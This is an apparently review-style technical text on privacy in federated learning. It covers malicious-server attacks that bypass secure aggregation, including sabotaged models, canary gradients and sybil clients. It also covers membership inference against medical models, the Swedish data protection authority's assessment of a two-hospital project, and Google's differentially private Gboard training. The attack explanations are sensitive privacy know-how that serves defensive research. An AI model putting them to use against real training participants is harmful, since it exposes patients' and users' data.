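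The server can also compare sums from rounds with different participants. If the sum is 21 with client 3 and 12 without it, and the other values haven't changed, client 3's value is 9. Real updates change between rounds, so the subtraction gives only an approximation. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that membership inference was more accurate when the attacker isolated only the features its classifier needed instead of the whole update. Hospitals are more exposed to this than phones because they take part repeatedly.

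A larger minimum group would help, but the experiments suggest only a little. Institutions often can't form large groups anyway. According to Zhao and colleagues, five to ten usually take part in a round. A minimum is still necessary to rule out groups of two.

Distributed differential privacy, which adds deliberate noise, is a better remedy. Each client adds a small share of the noise before masking its update, and the server sees only the sum with all the noise in it. If everyone follows the protocol, this reduces accuracy about as much as having a trusted server add the noise. It also limits what the finished result reveals, which secure aggregation alone does not. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), which describes a system for institutions that study immune cells, tests for this leakage separately. Its attacker checks how closely a donor's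 data fit the published patterns, because data that helped produce the patterns tend to fit them better.

### A server that sends out different models

A malicious server can choose the model each client trains, and so influence the updates that go into the sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that the server can use this control to bypass secure aggregation completely. The server sends the real model to its target and a sabotaged one to every other client.

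The sabotage relies on ReLU. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or below, none of the layer's neurons activate, whatever the data, so the layer's gradient is zero. Doing this throughout the network makes almost the whole update zero. In the worked example, clients 2 and 3 would contribute 0 instead of 7 and 9. The masks would still cancel, and the sum would equal client 1's value, 5.

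With FedAvg, the sabotaged clients return the weights they received, unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum. The attack needs no colluding clients or auxiliary data, and works equally well with any number of clients. It exposes one client's update per round, and the server can then use any of the inversion attacks that secure aggregation was meant to stop.

The sabotaged clients could easily notice that their gradients are zero, although the target could not. If they refuse to continue, too few clients remain to unmask the sum. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, the canary gradient, which is harder to spot. The server trains a tiny part of the model to react only to a particular image, so that this part's gradient is zero unless the image is in the batch. The server sends this model to the target and sends the other clients a nearly normal one in which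 the same few weights always have a zero gradient. If the entries for those weights in the sum aren't zero, the image was probably in the target's batch.

In tests on a 20-layer ResNet, the canary consisted of two weights, or 0.0007% of the model. The server needed auxiliary images to train it, but they could come from a different dataset. The attack never missed an image that was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128. Similar images caused more false positives in larger batches, but accuracy stayed above 96%. Clients can't reliably detect this attack by looking for zeros, because ordinary updates also contain many of them.

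The direct remedy is to make sure that all clients have the same model, as *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Pasquini and colleagues suggest two ways to do this:

- **Signed comparison.** Clients sign a short fingerprint of the model they received and exchange it through the server. Anyone who sees a mismatch stops. This can add a round of messages, which is a burden for phones that may soon go offline.
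- **Masks tied to the model.** Each pair computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model. If clients 1 and 2 have different models, one might add 3 while the other subtracts 8, so the masks don't cancel and the sum stays hidden. This needs no extra round.

Both need trustworthy public keys, and neither suits systems in which clients are supposed to have different models, such as personalised federated learning or asynchronous training, where clients start from different versions. Neither detects a harmful model that the server sends to everyone. For example, Fowl and colleagues' inserted layer can expose images even if every client receives it, though the server may not know which clients they came from.

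### Entries that only one client fills

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that doesn't require inspecting the model. Ordinary secure aggregation requires a minimum number of clients for the update as a whole. But if three clients' values at one entry are 0, 0 and 9, the sum reveals the 9. The proposed protocol reveals an entry's sum only if a minimum number of clients have nonzero values there, so a threshold of two would keep this entry hidden.

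A small group of randomly chosen users, called decryptors, controls the unmasking. The steps are:

1. each client adds an extra mask, shared with the decryptors, wherever its update isn't zero;
2. it sends the server a list of those positions, which the server forwards to the decryptors;
3. the decryptors count the clients listed for each entry, and return the combined extra masks only for entries that reach the threshold.

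If the server forged the lists, the decryptors would return masks that no client had used, and the entry would remain unreadable. In the first attack by Pasquini and colleagues, only the target contributes anything, so the server would get nothing useful.

Suimon and colleagues describe the added computation and communication as acceptable and the effect on model accuracy as minimal. To limit the overhead, they protect only selected fully connected layers, which make up 5–40% of the update. They also assume that fewer than a third of the decryptors drop out or collude.

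The lists are a weakness because they show the server which entries of each client's update are non-zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a small risk and leave property inference out of scope. But the canary attack only requires the server to learn whether an entry is zero. The server can learn this from the list if the canary is in a protected layer, and from the ordinary sum if it isn't. For a language model's embedding table, such lists would show which client had used which words, a link that standard secure aggregation hides.

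Counting contributors may also fail against Fowl and colleagues' layer. Two neighbouring neurons can each have many contributors, so the server would see both sums. The difference between those sums could still come from a single image.

### A server that brings its own clients

An operator that can register fake clients, known as sybils, can isolate an update without tampering with anyone's model. If the target is the only real client in the group, the server can subtract the sybils' updates from the sum. The sybils far exceed the number of colluding clients that the protocol allows, but the real client can't tell.

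*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch et al., 2023) uses sybils, or fake clients, to attack systems that combine secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy. In these systems, each client relies on the others to add most of the noise. Suppose the guarantee needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 clients, each adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, because the standard deviation of the summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. If 99 of the clients are fakes that add no noise, the target's update has only a tenth of the intended noise. Checking that everyone received the same model wouldn't prevent this, and the fakes could also satisfy a minimum group size or a per-element threshold.

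Trustworthy identities would make sybils harder to create, which is why Bonawitz and colleagues' 2017 protocol assumes a trusted directory of keys. But phones usually have no independent way of checking who else is taking part, and a directory run by the same company as the server would offer little protection against that company. In their 2016 version, Bonawitz and colleagues let the server pass on the keys and accepted that a malicious server could impersonate clients at that stage. They argued that the code for this step was small enough for outsiders to audit.

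Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves. In the example, each client would protect itself by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10, so the summed noise from 100 honest clients would have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10. Boenisch and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to make this kind of self-protection less likely in practice.

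Another approach divides the server's role between several organisations. In Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues' *PRoVEFL* (2026), clients encrypt their updates and split them among two or more servers, which can read individual updates only if they all collude. The servers can also prove that they combined the updates correctly. The design also deals with a drawback of ordinary secure aggregation, which makes it harder to spot clients that send harmful updates. But some rules for excluding such updates bring back the original privacy problem. Krum, which the system supports, selects the single update closest to the others, so its output is one client's update rather than a sum.

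## Two Swedish hospitals: whether shared model updates disclose patients

Region Halland, a public health-care provider on Sweden's west coast, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in nearby Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They chose federated learning so that neither would see the other's patient records. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the project.

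In autumn 2022, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator advises innovators on how the law applies to their plans. It published its conclusions in March 2023 as *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare*. The report is guidance rather than an enforcement decision, and the hospitals used no real patient data during the pilot.

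Under the plan, the hospitals would train a model to estimate each patient's probability of readmission from variables such as sex, age and length of stay, exchanging weights through a central server. Both would end up with a full copy of the model.

### Three legal questions

IMY first considered whether each hospital could lawfully train the model on its own patients' data, and thought it probably could. Swedish law lets care providers process patient data to develop and assure the quality of care. IMY read this rule as technology-neutral, so that what counts as quality work can change over time.

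The second question was whether the hospitals would be disclosing personal data to each other. IMY concluded in its English summary that they would, but in its full Swedish report only that disclosure couldn't be ruled out. It reasoned that the weights might retain information about patients, which two known types of attack, membership inference and model inversion, could extract. An attacker would need the trained model and its own training data, and each hospital would have both. The hospitals estimated that an attack would also take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, which IMY considered cumbersome but possible. Neither version relies on anyone having carried out such an attack.

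The third question was whether the hospitals had the legal basis they needed for such a disclosure, and IMY left it largely open. One Swedish authority can request information from another if the information isn't secret, but patient data generally is. IMY didn't assess whether an exception to secrecy applied, or whether either hospital could lawfully process data that came from the other.

IMY stressed that its conclusion might not apply to other forms of federated learning. It suggested exploring remedies such as simpler models, less training and differential privacy, but didn't examine them.

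IMY's description of the attacks has weaknesses. In its version of membership inference, the attacker runs its own records and some invented ones through the shared model, then trains a second model to tell the two groups apart. The second model might learn to recognise invented records rather than training data. In IMY's version of model inversion, the attacker adjusts an invented patient's details until the predicted probability of readmission approaches 1. IMY treats the result as a probable training record, but a model can also give a high probability to a very ill patient who wasn't in the training data. These flaws don't overturn the conclusion, because better attacks exist.

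### How membership inference works

Every patient in the hospitals' training data would have heart failure, so merely learning that someone's record was in it would reveal their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues gave a similar example in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016).

The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about records they were trained on. A model can also be confident about an easy case it wasn't trained on, so the attacker trains reference models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles.

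Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives to the record's correct outcome, and let $\varphi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. Among models trained on the record, $\varphi$ roughly follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$. Among the others, the mean is $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{out}}$. The attacker calculates

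$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\varphi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)} ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $\varphi$, and decides that the record was in the training data if $\Lambda$ is above a chosen threshold.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, use the same two distributions to measure how exposed a record is:

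$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attack always works. Suppose models are typically 98% confident with the record and 90% without it. The means of $\varphi$ are then about 3.9 and 2.2. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.99.

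Older versions of this attack needed more than 100 reference models, but a recent one needs only one or two. Knolle and colleagues used it on two publicly available chest X-ray models, with a third public model as the only reference. The attack scored 0.61 and 0.65 across all records. These scores aren't comparable with those from the usual test, which draws members and non-members from the same data, because the non-members in each test here came from a different hospital's dataset.

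A partner hospital would be better placed to attack. It has patients with the same disease, records the same variables, and can leave some of its patients out of training to get known non-members.

### What an attacker gains from many rounds

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr extended membership inference to federated learning in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2019). Their attack used gradients, the outputs of hidden layers and the loss on each record. They described an active version in which a participant tries to raise the shared model's loss on a record. If another participant's training then sharply lowers that loss, that participant probably has the record.

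Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, divide later attacks into those that use the updates and those that follow how the model's outputs change over time. A simple calculation shows what an update can reveal. Suppose a hospital sends the average gradient $g$ over $n$ patients, and the attacker computes the gradient $g_x$ for one patient. If that patient is among the $n$, then

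$$\langle g_x, g \rangle = \frac{\|g_x\|^2}{n} + \text{the contribution of the other patients} .$$

The first term is always positive and appears only if the patient is in the data. With a large $n$, one round gives only weak evidence. An attacker who sees many rounds can combine the evidence, although the rounds aren't independent tests because they use the same patients. The attacker can also track the loss on the record across versions of the model, since the loss may fall faster for a member. A user of the finished model doesn't see the earlier updates or versions.

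### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. One attack flags 70% of these members but also 30% of non-members. That is 700 members and 29,700 others, so only about 2% of the people it flags are members. A second attack flags 5% of members and one in 10,000 non-members. That is 50 members and about ten others, so about five in six of the people it flags are members. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 70% accurate and the second about 52.5%, but the second is far more useful to someone looking for patients with heart failure.

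An attack's success rate is an average over everyone in the data, even when measured at a low false-positive rate. Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately, using seven medical datasets that included X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and compared the models trained on a given record with those trained without it. They gave each patient the score of that patient's most exposed record.

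Overall, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients. Larger models left more patients highly exposed. On a set of skin images, no patients scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with the largest tested. The larger models were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues suggest that a model has to fit unusual cases closely to perform well on similar ones later, which would make some trade-off between privacy and accuracy unavoidable.

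Unusual patients were often the most exposed. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained to classify breast density, not to detect tumours. In emergency-department records from a US hospital, the most exposed 1% contained 31% more records from Black patients than expected, and 126% more from patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Group size explained only part of these differences.

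These attacks targeted finished models, which Knolle and colleagues trained without federated learning. They point out that federated training gives no protection against such attacks, because the attacker only needs the model's predictions. They didn't test what an attacker could learn from updates, though they describe access to updates as a greater threat.

The emergency-department data are the closest match to the Swedish project, because the models predicted hospital admission from 64 clinical variables. Some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. A partner hospital may know these facts about a patient it has also treated. An older or newer record of the same patient might also help an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifts the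 model's predictions for that patient's future records, even if their health has changed.

However, Knolle and colleagues ran most of these tests on networks with about 1.5 million weights, and a readmission model could be much smaller. A simple model has less capacity to memorise individuals, but that doesn't make it safe. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes logistic regression, a simple method common in medicine, as particularly exposed, because an attacker can sometimes calculate a training record directly. The calculation it cites assumes that the attacker already knows every other record, whereas a partner hospital would know only its own.

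### Why two participants is the worst case

With only two participants, each can calculate the other's update exactly by removing its own share from the combined model. Suppose hospital A has 600 patients and hospital B has 400, and the server averages their updates in proportion to patient numbers. If A sent 0.44 for one model weight and got back 0.50, then B must have sent (1,000 × 0.50 − 600 × 0.44) / 400 = 0.59. A can do this for every weight in every round, as long as it knows how many patients B has.

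IMY based its conclusion on the trained model and didn't mention this subtraction, so it understated what the hospitals could learn. Each hospital would see the other's updates just as an honest-but-curious server would. If the model were a fully connected network, a hospital could try the exact attacks on its first layer, although several local steps per round would make them harder. Secure aggregation wouldn't prevent the subtraction, because it reveals the sum of the two hospitals' updates.

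With three hospitals, the same subtraction gives only the combined update of the other two. More participants also make it harder to tell where a patient was treated. With two, any training record that isn't the attacker's own must belong to the other hospital, and IMY describes both attacks as ending with this inference.

### Noise and encryption in practice

Several researchers have tested remedies with the Swedish case in mind. Brännvall, Linge and Östman (2023) responded directly to IMY's report in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning for health data*, but they used public data that didn't come from Swedish patients. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 records from the Framingham heart study in the US and an image classifier on about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions.

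Adding noise for differential privacy hardly affected the logistic regression's accuracy, which was 68.9% without noise and 67.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 64.7% without noise to 35.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Even at $\varepsilon = 30$, a very weak privacy guarantee, it was only 45.1%.

With suitable settings, homomorphic encryption had almost no effect on accuracy. Brännvall and colleagues trained only the classifier's last layer, which had 3,591 weights. Encrypting, adding and decrypting updates of this size took about 22 milliseconds with an encryption scheme called CKKS. The larger of two CKKS settings increased the size of an update from 92 to 334 kilobytes. The researchers estimated that an encrypted update of all 11.5 million weights would take up nearly 460 megabytes.

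In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) used Swedish national health registers to predict whether 660,427 people would have a heart attack or develop heart failure within four years. They divided the data into four parts to match the populations of four counties, and trained the models over the internet on computers run by three organisations. None of the organisations was a hospital, and real hospitals' data might differ more from one another.

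In the table, AUC is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for someone who later had one of these conditions than for someone who didn't. "Cases found" is the share of people with a later diagnosis whom the model flagged.

| Training method | Neural network: AUC | Cases found | Time | Logistic regression: AUC | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.672 | 16.6% | 7 seconds | 0.670 | 20.5% |
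| Federated, no protection | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10 h 29 min | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated, with noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 17 h 25 min | 0.623 | 1.8% |
| Federated, with encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 17 h 42 min | 0.664 | 20.5% |

Noise harmed the models more than the AUC figures suggest. With noise, the neural network found fewer than half as many cases, and the logistic regression found hardly any. The logistic regression also had almost no privacy guarantee, because its $\varepsilon$ was 10,000. The neural network's $\varepsilon$ was 1, but clients added noise in each of 250 rounds. Privacy losses add up across rounds, so the guarantee for the whole training process is much weaker than an $\varepsilon$ of 1 suggests.

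Sharma and colleagues attribute part of the extra seven hours to encryption, but their measurements suggest that encrypting and decrypting updates contributed little. The two steps together took 0.02 seconds per update, or about five seconds over 250 rounds. The version with noise used no encryption and was almost as slow. Encrypted updates were large, at 5.4 megabytes for a network with 66 weights, so sending them may have taken longer. For logistic regression, all three federated versions took about 19 minutes.

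Sharma and colleagues conclude that encryption was the more practical choice for their application. But encryption and noise protect against different attackers. Encryption hides updates from the server, while IMY was concerned about what one hospital could learn about the other's patients. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the clients decrypt the combined update after every round to continue training. The result is almost identical to what they would have received without encryption, so accuracy hardly changes and the model reveals just as much about patients. With two hospitals, each could still subtract its own share from the combined update to obtain the other's.

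Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest keeping the finished model from the hospitals. Each hospital would encrypt the model with its own key, delete its unencrypted copy and have an outside company run the encrypted version. The hospital would then see only predictions. This would make some attacks harder, but the attack that Knolle and colleagues studied needs just one prediction for the targeted patient.

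Noise can protect against the other hospital, provided that the differential privacy guarantee covers whole patients rather than single records. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger guarantees reduced the risk for all patients. At $\varepsilon = 1$, though, some patients were still more exposed than the guarantee for a single record would allow, because they had several records. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy than the Swedish results suggest, and cite recent work in which strong guarantees reduced it only slightly.

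### After the report

Valadi and colleagues write that the hospitals' project "was not extended" because of IMY's conclusion. They describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion, but IMY named membership inference and model inversion. The failure of gradient matching on large vision models therefore doesn't resolve IMY's objection. Valadi and colleagues also say it remains open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data, such as the hospitals' tables.

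They think the Swedish authorities are now more favourable to such techniques, and cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a government inquiry into how public bodies can share data while protecting privacy. The inquiry concluded in June 2026 that public bodies should use privacy-enhancing technology, including federated learning, more than they do, and that existing law allows this. It identified perceived legal uncertainty as an obstacle and proposed that the government should commission work on differential privacy in health care.

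IMY has continued to advise on specific projects. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes trusted execution environments, reports in *Sweden's Data Protection Authority Issues Landmark GDPR Guidance on Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) that IMY has published guidance based on a project with Volvo and Ericsson.

However, care providers remain unsure about data protection, AI and how different laws fit together, according to a survey by IMY and Sweden's eHealth agency, E-hälsomyndigheten. The 2026 inquiry didn't remove the need for a legal basis whenever these techniques involve personal data, so two hospitals with a similar plan would still have to answer the third question that IMY left open.

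## Google's Gboard keyboard: training with differential privacy

Adding noise badly damaged some of the models in the Swedish tests, but Google has trained language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, with differential privacy and little loss of quality, largely because thousands of phones contribute to every round. The Gboard models suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank possible corrections. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google trained more than 20 of them, each for one language in one region and with between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights.

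### Clipping, noise and accounting

Google uses FedAvg with three additions. The first is clipping. A phone with unusual text might send a very large update, so each phone shrinks its update $\Delta$ to at most a fixed length $C$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta\|}\right) .$$

For British English, Xu and colleagues set $C$ to 5. A phone scales an update of length 20 down to length 5 before sending it, but sends an update of length 3 unchanged. Each phone can therefore shift the sum of the updates by at most 5, whatever its user has typed.

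Next, the server adds random noise to every entry of the sum. In the simplest version, the noise has a standard deviation of $zC$, where $z$ is the noise multiplier. Google mostly used $z = 7$, which gives a standard deviation of 35. The server then divides the sum by the number of phones, usually at least 6,500, which reduces the noise to about 0.005 per entry. The noise needed for a given guarantee doesn't depend on how many phones take part, so using more phones leaves less noise in the average, an advantage that a project with five hospitals doesn't have.

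The last step is accounting. Every round produces a new model, and an attacker who sees many of them can average out some of the noise. Google tracks the total loss with a measure called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), written $\rho$. One noisy sum costs a participating phone

$$\rho = \frac{1}{2z^2} ,$$

and the costs of separate rounds add up. With $z = 7$, one round costs about 0.01 and five rounds cost about 0.05. At the end, Google converts the total into an epsilon, with $\delta$ set to one in ten billion.

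### Why Gboard uses DP-FTRL

The standard method, DP-SGD, adds fresh noise at every step, and its guarantees are strongest when participants are chosen at random. If the server picks $k$ of $n$ people at random for each step, an attacker can't be sure who took part, and the same guarantee needs only about $k/n$ as much noise. With 6,500 of an estimated 4.2 million phones in Spain, $k/n$ would be about 0.15%.

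But the server can't pick phones at random, because it can use only those available at the time. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, designed DP-FTRL to work without random selection. The name stands for "differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader"; follow-the-regularized-leader is an older learning algorithm.

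In DP-FTRL, the current weights depend on the sum of all updates so far, so accuracy depends on the noise in that running total. The server groups rounds into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, and adds noise once to each group's total. To get the running total after seven rounds, it adds the noisy totals for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the result includes three portions of noise instead of seven. After 1,023 rounds, it includes ten instead of 1,023.

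However, each update now belongs to 11 groups in a run of 1,024 rounds, so protecting a phone that takes part once requires noise with 11 times the variance for the same $\rho$. Even so, the noise in the running total after 1,023 rounds has a variance of 110 units instead of 1,023, which makes its standard deviation only about a third as large.

If a phone takes part twice, both updates can fall in the same group and change the group's total by twice as much. The guarantee therefore depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds separate its updates. Google put a timer on each phone that stopped it from rejoining for two to six days. Repeated contributions are easy to miscount. Kairouz and colleagues missed some of them in the original conference version of their paper and later published a correction.

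Newer versions of DP-FTRL add noise in each round that cancels part of the noise from earlier rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that one such method cut a production model's $\rho$ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged.

### The guarantees Google has reported

Google released its first Gboard model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, in February 2022. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) gives its $\rho$ as 0.81, which corresponds to an epsilon of 8.9. For the models that Xu and colleagues described in 2023, epsilon ranged from 4.49 to 13.69. Guarantees were generally stronger where more people used the keyboard, as these next-word models show:

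| Model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| French (France) | 2.79 million | 1,280 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |

The number of times a phone could take part also affected $\rho$. One US English model trained for 2,800 rounds with a two-day timer, so a phone could take part up to seven times, and its $\rho$ was 1.31. Another trained for 1,360 rounds with a six-day timer, which limited each phone to two rounds, and its $\rho$ was 0.25.

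In live tests in five European countries, users picked the new models' suggestions 3% to 8% more often than those of the older, simpler models. The first US English model replaced a neural network trained without differential privacy. Users picked the new model's suggestions 0.39% less often, but its predictions matched what they typed 0.11% more often.

By February 2024, Google had more than 30 differentially private language models in Gboard, according to Xu and Zhang (2024), *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. The strongest guarantee was an epsilon of 0.994 for Portuguese in Brazil, with more than 12,000 phones per round and at most two rounds per phone. A later revision of McMahan and colleagues' 2024 paper states that by May 2025 Google had replaced all its remaining federated language models with differentially private ones. The newly launched models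 in that paper had epsilons from 1.23 to 11.58.

These figures cover all the intermediate models sent to phones, so they also apply to attacks by another client. But each figure applies to a single training run, and Xu and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning the settings or choosing the final version. A phone may also help train several models. In Spain, the next-word model had a $\rho$ of 0.35 and the model that ranks corrections had a $\rho$ of 0.89. A phone that contributed to both could have a combined $\rho$ of 1.24, or an epsilon of about 11.

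### Protecting a record or a user

Gboard clips each phone's whole update, so the privacy guarantee covers all the training examples on that phone together. For a record-level guarantee, the training program would clip each example's gradient instead.

If someone types their home address in 50 messages, a record-level guarantee with an epsilon of 1 strictly limits what any single message can reveal. For all 50 messages together, the limit rises to an epsilon of 50, which gives no protection in practice. Gboard's epsilon would cover all 50 messages together.

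Google's guarantee applies to each device rather than each person. The epsilon for someone who uses two participating phones can be twice as high. If a family shares a tablet, the guarantee covers everything they type on it.

### What an epsilon buys

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether someone's phone was in the training data. If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

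$$\frac{P(\text{in} \mid \text{model})}{P(\text{out} \mid \text{model})} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})} .$$

The table shows the most certain an attacker can become that a phone was included, for two starting points.

| Epsilon | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 13.69 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

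Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 1 strong and 10 reasonable. Calling 10 reasonable is generous, since an epsilon of 8 already allows an attacker near certainty. However, epsilon sets an upper limit on leakage that holds even if the attacker knows everyone else's data and sees every intermediate model. Xu and Zhang cite research suggesting that real models may leak less.

### Who adds the noise

Suppose a guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the sum of 6,500 updates. There are four ways to add it:

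| Method | Who adds the noise | Noise in the sum | Whom users must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | The server | $\sigma$ | The server's operator |
| Local | Each phone adds $\sigma$ | About $81\sigma$ | Only the software on their own phone |
| Distributed | Each phone adds about $\sigma/81$ and masks its update | $\sigma$ | The masking protocol, and enough other phones to add their share |
| Trusted hardware | A published program on protected hardware | $\sigma$ | The hardware's makers, and whoever checks the program |

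The models from 2023 used central noise. For two of them, Google also used secure aggregation, but the server still received the exact sum before adding the noise. Secure aggregation made training noticeably slower. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's older system also used distributed noise.

Google used local noise to find words missing from its dictionaries. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, report that this method took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. Its guarantee against the server was also weak, with an epsilon of 10 per phone per day. The version on trusted hardware found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an epsilon of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, per phone per week. At that epsilon, an attacker who is 50% confident in a guess about a phone's data can become at most 75% confident. This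 stronger guarantee holds only if the hardware is secure, an assumption the local method did not need.

### Training on trusted hardware

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, presents trusted hardware as a way to avoid the fragility and overhead of the cryptography used for distributed noise. It calls training models on such hardware a promising next step. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) had already described a production system for collecting statistics in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced that Google was using trusted hardware to train Gboard models.

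The new system works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program, including the code that adds noise, in a public log.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and attaches a policy that names the permitted program.
3. A key service, which also runs on trusted hardware, releases the decryption keys only to protected machines running that program.
4. The program trains the model and releases only noisy results.

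The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days. The key service also records how far training has got, so the operator can't repeat a round many times and average out the noise.

Outsiders can now check the server's program. The new system also improves the privacy guarantee, because the server has all the data before training starts and can space out each phone's contributions. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system used some phones up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new one used each phone at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For a $\rho$ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 in the old system.

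The new system also lets more phones contribute. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Google compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model trained on trusted hardware had a $\rho$ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. Google's published conversions for similar values suggest epsilons of about 4 and 7.5. Typing speed and the share of words that users changed were about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

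Van Overveldt and Ramage mention side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing, as one of the hardware's known weaknesses. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes the underlying design, suggests that cryptography could later provide a second layer of protection. The operator can also still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not their contents. If Google could hide which uploads are used, it could count random selection towards the privacy guarantee. DP-FTRL was designed to work without this benefit.

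### The dispute over large epsilons

Kairouz and colleagues argue that training with differential privacy is much better in practice than training without it, even if epsilon is large. The membership figures seem to suggest otherwise. But reconstruction is usually harder than membership inference, because the attacker has to choose among many possibilities instead of two. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability $p$ without the victim's data, then

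$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta .$$

For a random six-digit code, $p$ is one in a million. The limit is about 0.3% at an epsilon of 8, but 88% at 13.69. For a random 20-digit number, the limit is about one in ten billion even at 13.69, and almost all of that comes from $\delta$. A guarantee with a large epsilon can therefore protect long, unpredictable text but give a short code little protection.

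Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker who has the finished model and knows every training record except one. For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record directly. For neural networks, the attacker trains a second network to reconstruct the missing record from the model's weights. Both attacks worked on unprotected models, but differential privacy could stop them with very little loss of accuracy. This is encouraging because few real attackers would know so much.

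Researchers measure this protection with reconstruction robustness. If $z$ is the true record and $\hat{z}$ the attacker's guess, a training method is $(\eta, \gamma)$-robust when

$$P\big(\text{error}(z, \hat{z}) \le \eta\big) \le \gamma .$$

In other words, the chance of a reconstruction with error $\eta$ or less is at most $\gamma$. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) warns that these numbers may mean little on their own, because they depend on what the attacker already knows and how the researcher measures error. For example, an average chest X-ray might count as a good copy of many patients' scans even if the attacker has learned nothing from the model. Researchers therefore need to compare results with what the attacker could achieve without the model.

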